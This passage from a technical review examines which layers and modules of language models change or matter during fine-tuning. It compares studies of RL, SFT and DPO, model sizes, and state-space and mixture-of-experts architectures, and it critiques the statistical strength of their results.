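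Rounding also affects comparisons between layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found one exception to the even spread, the normalisation layers, which barely changed. These layers rescale the vectors inside the network, and their weights are often much larger than those in the main matrices. Larger weights need larger changes to remain different after rounding. A weight of 0.5, for example, has to change by about 0.002, which takes about 2,000 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000001. Rounding alone could therefore explain much of this exception.

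The same effect could help explain why two studies of weight updates disagree about depth. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that most RL updates in its 7-billion-parameter models were in the intermediate layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found an even spread. The two studies may just have examined different models. But if the middle layers of some models have smaller weights, more of the updates to those layers would survive rounding. Repeating the layer comparison with 32-bit weights would test this explanation.

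### Training a single layer by reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied RL layer by layer in *Is One Layer Enough?* and report that training a single layer can match training all the parameters. The layers that contributed most were in the middle of the network, and those near either end contributed substantially less. The rankings of layers by contribution were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, model families and RL algorithms.

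This is compatible with the even spread of updates that Mukherjee and colleagues observed, because a layer that changes little in joint training may still produce the whole improvement when trained alone, as layer B does in the earlier toy model.

The result is closer to Mid-Block tuning under SFT than to the DPO experiment. But a ranking that stays similar across datasets and algorithms may mostly reflect the pretrained network, as with ILA. The top-ranked layers could be those where a small change can best influence the output, whatever the model is learning.

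The DPO tests on Qwen2.5-7B showed that a comparison between training one block and training the full model can depend heavily on the learning rate. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each and include random subsets of the same size, like the control proposed for ILA.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and found that the model's representations changed most around layer 12 of 28, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. After training, the vectors at layer 12 reflected progress through a game more clearly and the turn number less clearly. A statistic for how well the vectors separated by turn fell from 5,285 to 316, though the separation returned in later layers.

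In OLMo2 after SFT, by contrast, representations changed most sharply near the output. But the models, tasks and measures also differ, so this comparison can't show that the training objective moved the changes towards the middle layers.

Some evidence points to the output end instead. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) argues that RL benefits from quickly shaping the classifier, the part that turns the final vectors into token scores. Its classifier-first method sped up training and made the models more confident. Faster training doesn't show that changing the classifier alone would be enough. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* also found a slightly larger maximum change in the output matrix after RL than after SFT on reasoning responses. A maximum can depend on a single weight, so this is weak evidence that RL works mainly through the output matrix.

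### Supervised training on reasoning data

Shi and colleagues applied ILA to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using two sets of worked solutions. The first, LIMO, has 817 maths problems with solutions from human experts and AI systems, including DeepSeek R1. The second, s1.1, has 1,000 questions with reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. Training was still supervised, so the experiment changed the data but not the training objective.

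The top 75% of modules in the two rankings had a Jaccard overlap of 0.86, compared with about 0.60 by chance. The rankings shared about 77% of the bottom quarter, and the index corrected for chance was 0.70. This agreement is clear but somewhat weaker than among conversation datasets, which shared 82 to 89% of the bottom quarter on Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B. It is also less surprising than agreement between very different datasets would be, since both datasets contain long reasoning and partly come from the same AI system.

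Shi and colleagues then froze about a quarter of the modules during full fine-tuning on LIMO:

| Modules trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.00% | 13.33% |
| Top 75% | 79.00% | 16.67% |

AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, so the gain there is one problem, from four correct answers to five. The gain on MATH500 is ten problems, from 385 to 395. If 40 answers changed between right and wrong, with each direction equally likely, a net gain of ten would be about 1.6 standard deviations. The result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

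The comparison also leaves out the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much training on LIMO helped. Shi and colleagues didn't compare their choice of frozen modules with a random one, or repeat the test while fine-tuning only 10 to 30% of the modules. The experiment suggests that freezing a quarter of the modules does little harm on reasoning data, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a few modules is enough.

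In a more restrictive test, Zhu and colleagues trained only their input-end adapter in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short solutions with the long reasoning removed. This shortened the models' reasoning, with some loss of accuracy.

One added block was therefore enough to change how long the models reasoned. The block changed how they used abilities they already had, so the result doesn't show that one block could teach a base model to solve harder problems. Because Zhu and colleagues placed the adapter only at the input, the experiment also doesn't show whether another depth would work as well.

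### Comparing objectives on the same model

Mukherjee and colleagues provide the closest existing comparison between objectives, using the same measure of changed weights for several kinds of training. They argue that sparsity depends mainly on whether the training responses resemble what the model would already write. SFT with rejection sampling meets this condition because the model writes the training responses itself.

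| Model | Training | Responses close to the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | No | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT with rejection sampling | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Repeated rejection sampling and SFT | Yes | 69.4% |

SFT can therefore produce sparse updates and DPO dense ones, so the objective is a poor predictor of how sparse an update will be. The penalty commonly used in RL to keep a model close to its starting point also made little difference. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. But the published models in the table come from different training set-ups, and differences in learning rate could explain part of the pattern.

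Mukherjee and colleagues also compared which weights changed in different runs. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They then compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used different data and a different seed. Of the weights changed in one run, 59.1% had also changed in the second, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Of the weights changed in the second run, 33.2% had also changed in the first, compared with 12.9% expected by chance.

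The overlap between DPO and PRIME is evidence that two objectives can change many of the same weights in one model. But changes to small weights are more likely to survive rounding, and both runs started from the same weights, so some overlap could occur even if the model learned different things in each run. The comparison is also between individual weights, while ranking layers requires knowing which layers are enough or which ones training can't do without.

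Shi and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama and Mistral models on conversation data and those of a Qwen model on reasoning data. They didn't compare the two kinds of data on one model, so their rankings can't separate the effect of the data from that of the model. They also didn't use ILA with DPO or RL. In the equal-step runs, switching the same model from language modelling to a contrastive objective changed its depth profile, but those runs didn't include preference training or RL.

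The simplest next step would be to change only the data, by running ILA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LIMA and comparing the resulting conversation ranking with the two reasoning rankings. If its overlap with them were also about 0.86, the ranking would seem to depend little on whether the data teach conversation or reasoning. A much lower overlap would suggest that the two kinds of data need changes in different modules.

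To compare objectives, researchers could start from one model and have it answer a set of maths problems. They could use its correct answers for SFT, pairs of correct and incorrect answers for DPO, and the same problems for GRPO. This would keep the starting weights the same and the source of the responses similar. Training each of five depth segments at three learning rates would take 45 runs across the three objectives. Training the full model at three learning rates per objective would take another nine runs and provide tuned baselines.

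Part of this design already exists for models that handle images and text. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) freezes chosen layers during GRPO and keeps the other training settings the same. Adding SFT and DPO runs from the same starting model would allow a direct comparison of the objectives, if each run had a suitable learning rate.

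## Model size and architecture

The best-known results on layer choice come from transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Several studies include smaller or larger models, but they test different things:

| Study | Models | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of the modules | Conversation scores rose slightly at both sizes, but HellaSwag fell at 13B |
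| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2, 1B to 32B | LoRA on some fifths of the network's depth | The best choice beat LoRA on every block at 7B, 13B and 32B, but its width varied |
| *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* | Qwen2.5 and Llama, 0.5B to 7B | Ranking layers by importance | Early layers ranked high in every model |
| Billa | OPT and Pythia, 125M to 6.9B | Where representations change | Change increased towards the output at every size |
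| Abbes and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 0.6B to 70B | Whether the blocks a model depends on most also change most | The two rankings were opposed up to 14B and nearly unrelated at 32B and 70B |

### ILA and Mid-Block tuning at other sizes

Llama 2-13B has 40 blocks and therefore 281 modules. Shi and colleagues trained it with LoRA on two datasets, first on all the modules and then with about a quarter of them frozen:

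| Dataset and modules trained | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, all | 53.85 | 63.08 | 6.16 | 3.79 |
| LIMA, lowest quarter frozen | 54.33 | 62.04 | 6.25 | 3.91 |
| No Robots, all | 54.08 | 61.73 | 5.72 | 4.24 |
| No Robots, lowest quarter frozen | 54.45 | 61.13 | 5.88 | 4.37 |

The conversation scores rose by 0.09 to 0.16 points, about as much as in most of the smaller models. HellaSwag scores fell by 1.04 and 0.60 percentage points, although they rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons on the 7B and 8B models. If Shi and colleagues used the full validation set of about 10,000 questions, the larger drop is about 100 questions, and the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain it.

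The paper concludes that the benefits probably extend to even larger models. But the 13B experiment didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen frozen modules, so it can't show that the ranking caused the gains. The paper also doesn't report 13B results for the more important test, training only the top 10 to 30% of modules.

Mid-Block tuning covers a wider range of sizes. These are the GSM8K results for the three larger OLMo2 models:

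| Model | Best place for LoRA | Share of blocks | Accuracy | LoRA on every block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 20–40% of depth | One fifth | 37.5% | 28% |
| OLMo2-13B | 20–80% of depth | Three fifths | 30% | 27% |
| OLMo2-32B | 20–60% of depth | Two fifths | 32% | 29% |

The best share of blocks to train rises and then falls as model size increases. All three choices include the blocks between 20% and 40% of depth. Training only one end of the network worked badly. LoRA on the first fifth of the blocks gave 22% at 13B and 25% at 32B. LoRA on the last fifth of OLMo2-1B gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for LoRA on every block.

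The method's advantage over ordinary LoRA shrinks from 9.5 points at 7B to 3 points at the two larger sizes. With 1,319 test problems, a 3-point gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and Zhao and colleagues picked the best of several arrangements for each model. The results for the larger models are therefore much weaker evidence for the method than the 7B result.

In the baseline, with LoRA on every block, the 32B model solved only one percentage point more of the problems than the 7B model. Larger models usually do much better at school maths, so something in the training or scoring, such as the required answer format, may have limited their scores. If so, the best blocks to train may be the ones that help most with that restriction, which could be different from the best blocks for learning maths.

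### How the depth profile changes with size

Billa extended the measurements of representation change to six larger models. A positive slope again means that change increases towards the output. The equal-step runs force every block's weights to change at the same relative rate. All these slopes are for next-token prediction on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Block design | Standard training | Equal steps |
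|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| OPT-2.7B | Sequential | 0.179 | Not run |
| OPT-6.7B | Sequential | 0.197 | Not run |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | −0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Parallel | 0.150 | Not run |
| Pythia-6.9B | Parallel | 0.147 | Not run |

Under standard training, the slopes barely depend on size. This comparison mixes two training methods, because Billa used full fine-tuning up to 1.4 billion parameters and LoRA above that to save memory. But the slopes also depend little on size when only LoRA runs are compared. The smallest models' LoRA slopes, calculated from Billa's measurements at each depth, are 0.157 for OPT and 0.132 for Pythia, slightly below those of the larger models.

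The equal-step results change more. Among the smallest models, OPT's slope is 0.296 higher than Pythia's, which had suggested that sequential blocks have a depth pattern that parallel blocks lack. Above 1 billion parameters, Pythia's slope is 0.166 higher than OPT's. Billa describes this as a narrowing of the difference between block designs, but the difference has also reversed direction, so the higher slope of sequential blocks in the small models doesn't carry over to the larger ones. With two sizes per family and no equal-step runs above 1.4 billion parameters, the results can't show what happens in still larger models.

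Abbes and colleagues extended the comparison to 70 billion parameters using a different measure. They ranked blocks by necessity (the loss from skipping a block) and by plasticity (the size of its LoRA update), then averaged the Spearman correlation between the two rankings over the tasks. If three blocks rank 1, 2, 3 by necessity and 3, 2, 1 by plasticity, the correlation is −1.

The correlation was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, and close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The early blocks were still the most necessary in these two models, but some of them also had large updates. The tendency for weights to change most near the output may therefore weaken in very large models.

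A correlation between two measures doesn't show which blocks are worth training. Abbes and colleagues tested this by comparing LoRA training on the sixth of the blocks with the largest updates to LoRA training on the sixth with the smallest. In Llama-3.1-70B, each set has 14 of the 80 blocks. Training the blocks with the largest updates gave better results on 7 of 10 tasks, in a single run. If the two sets were equally good, the large-update set would still win at least 7 of 10 tasks about one time in six by chance.

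Across the smaller models, the share of tasks on which the most-changed blocks won tended to rise with size, from 27% in Qwen3-0.6B to 80% in Qwen3-32B. It was 43% in Llama-3.2-1B. These shares reflect only which set of blocks won, not by how much, and most of the differences were small. Even random rankings won 57% and 63% of the comparisons in two 8B models. In a further test on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, scored by each task's own main measure, the most-changed blocks won only 23% of comparisons in the Llama models and 29% in the Qwen models. The apparent effect of size could therefore depend on how the tasks are scored.

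The 70B test also compares two small sets of blocks only with each other, so it can't show that training either set works nearly as well as training the whole model. Its tasks cover code, maths, knowledge and reading, but not conversation or refusal. The largest model in ILA's published results has 13 billion parameters, and the largest in Mid-Block tuning's has 32 billion.

### Using one model's ranking for another

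Reusing a module ranking across model families would avoid the need to compute a new one for each. Shi and colleagues compared the top 75% of modules in Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B and found Jaccard overlaps of 0.66 to 0.75, where about 0.60 would be expected by chance. The two models share 38 to 57% of their lowest-ranked quarter, while rankings of the same model from different datasets share 82 to 89%.

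The two models may agree on little more than which types of matrix matter. The published overlaps between their rankings are close to 0.69, which, as noted earlier, is the value expected when two rankings share only a preference for feed-forward matrices.

Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral on No Robots using Llama's ranking to choose which modules to freeze:

| Modules trained in Mistral-7B | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
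|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.95 | 62.90 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
| Top 75%, Llama's ranking | 62.10 | 63.21 | 6.29 | 4.72 |
| Top 75%, Mistral's ranking | 62.14 | 62.80 | 6.42 | 4.87 |

The paper describes transfer between models as feasible but less effective than transfer between datasets. Using Llama's ranking to choose which Mistral modules to freeze did no harm, but it improved the MT-Bench score by only 0.04 points over training everything. Freezing a random quarter of Mistral's modules might have done as well, but the paper didn't test this. It also didn't compare the run that trained only the top 30% by Llama's ranking with one that trained a random 30%.

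The comparison also provides little evidence about architecture. Shi and colleagues say the two models have different architectures, but both are transformers with 32 blocks and the same seven types of matrix in each block. They differ mainly in their pretraining, the details of attention and the sizes of some matrices.

Broader patterns may transfer better than exact rankings. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* found that some of the five most important layers were consistently among the first 10 to 15% in three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models. Layers at 30 to 60% of depth varied most between tasks. The method ranks layers by removing their contribution, so its result fits the finding that transformers depend most on their early blocks, but it doesn't show that those blocks are the best ones to train.

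Choosing layers separately for each model is safer than reusing one list. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) used similarity measurements to select half the layers in Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and reports results matching those from training every layer. This supports using the same selection method across model families, but not the same list of layers. Even within one model, a list may not suit every task. *GRASS* (2026) ranked the layers of TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters, by gradient size and found that the rankings differed clearly between tasks.

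### State-space models

Each block in a state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it at every token, instead of using attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones. Abbes and colleagues found that necessity and plasticity were positively correlated in all four Mamba models they tested, which had 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Weights changed most in the middle blocks, while skipping blocks near either end did the most harm, but the two regions overlapped.

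The correlation was also positive (0.54) in RWKV6-3B, another model without standard attention. It was close to zero in Zamba2-2.7B (0.05), which combines Mamba blocks with attention. It was also close to zero in Falcon-Mamba-7B (−0.02), the largest model of the Mamba type, unlike in the smaller ones.

Zamba2 allows a comparison within one model because only nine of its 54 layers contain attention. These nine received 36.3% of the total LoRA update, more than twice their share of the layers, but accounted for only 10.4% of necessity. This fits the idea that attention layers change easily even when they are not very necessary. However, the paper describes the attention blocks as shared. If they use the same weights in all nine places, the training signals from those places add up, which could make the updates larger.

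Abbes and colleagues suggest that a transformer depends heavily on its first block because the input enters there, whereas every Mamba block reads the current token directly. This explanation is doubtful because Mamba's later blocks also work on the output of earlier ones. Removing the first block from the rankings weakened the negative correlation in transformers but didn't reverse it, so the first block can't be the whole explanation. Abbes and colleagues propose a better test, feeding the original token vectors into every block of a transformer to see whether the negative correlation disappears.

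The difference between architectures may matter when a model learns several tasks in a row. Abbes and colleagues used LoRA to train the same blocks on one task and then on a second. They calculated a forgetting ratio by dividing the model's perplexity on the first task after the second round of training by its perplexity before that round. In transformers, the ratio averaged 3.24 when they trained the blocks that change most and 2.33 when they trained those that change least. In the state-space models, the ratios were 2.11 and 2.00, too close to tell apart.

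The most-changed blocks of the transformers also learned the first task better, reaching a perplexity of 1.71 compared with 2.00, so they had somewhat more to forget. But the difference in learning is smaller than the difference in forgetting. The greater forgetting is another reason not to choose transformer blocks simply because their weights change the most.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Choosing where to train therefore means choosing experts as well as blocks, and most of the available studies are about experts.

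*Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a study of depth. It measured how supervised fine-tuning changed the use of experts in Mixtral and OLMoE. When training included the attention modules, the changes were concentrated in the first 4 and last 8 blocks of Mixtral, and in the first 3 and last 5 of OLMoE, which are half of OLMoE's 16 blocks. Training only the feed-forward modules produced smaller changes, spread more evenly over the blocks.

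These results show where routing changed, but they don't identify which blocks needed training. Training attention in an early block changes the inputs to every later router, so routing can change in a block whose own weights contribute little to the new behaviour.

Selecting experts by how often the router uses them seems to help. In *HELLoRA* (2026), training the most-used experts in each block beat training randomly chosen ones by 2.4 points on GSM8K, with the random result averaged over five seeds. Random experts did slightly better than LoRA on the full model, and the least-used experts did worse. The random selection is a better control than any in ILA's selective test, but every block still had trained experts. *From Experts to Sub-experts* (2026) selects smaller parts within the experts, again separately in each block.

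The studies disagree about which modules matter. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that training only the experts gave the best results on new tasks. In *HELLoRA*, removing LoRA from the attention modules reduced accuracy the most. One possible reason for the difference is that *HELLoRA* trains only a few experts per block, which may leave more for the attention modules to learn.

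None of these four studies compares training a few blocks of a mixture-of-experts model with training all its blocks. Zhao and colleagues leave such models to future work, and Shi and colleagues ranked modules only in models without experts. There appears to be no published test of either method on a mixture-of-experts model.

In a mixture-of-experts model, ILA would have more matrices to rank per block. Mixtral has eight experts per block, so each block has 28 matrices besides the router, compared with seven in Llama 2. An expert that the router rarely uses on the training data would have little effect on the loss and would probably get a low score. Freezing it could be harmless on similar text, but the ranking wouldn't show whether that expert needs to change for other kinds of prompts.
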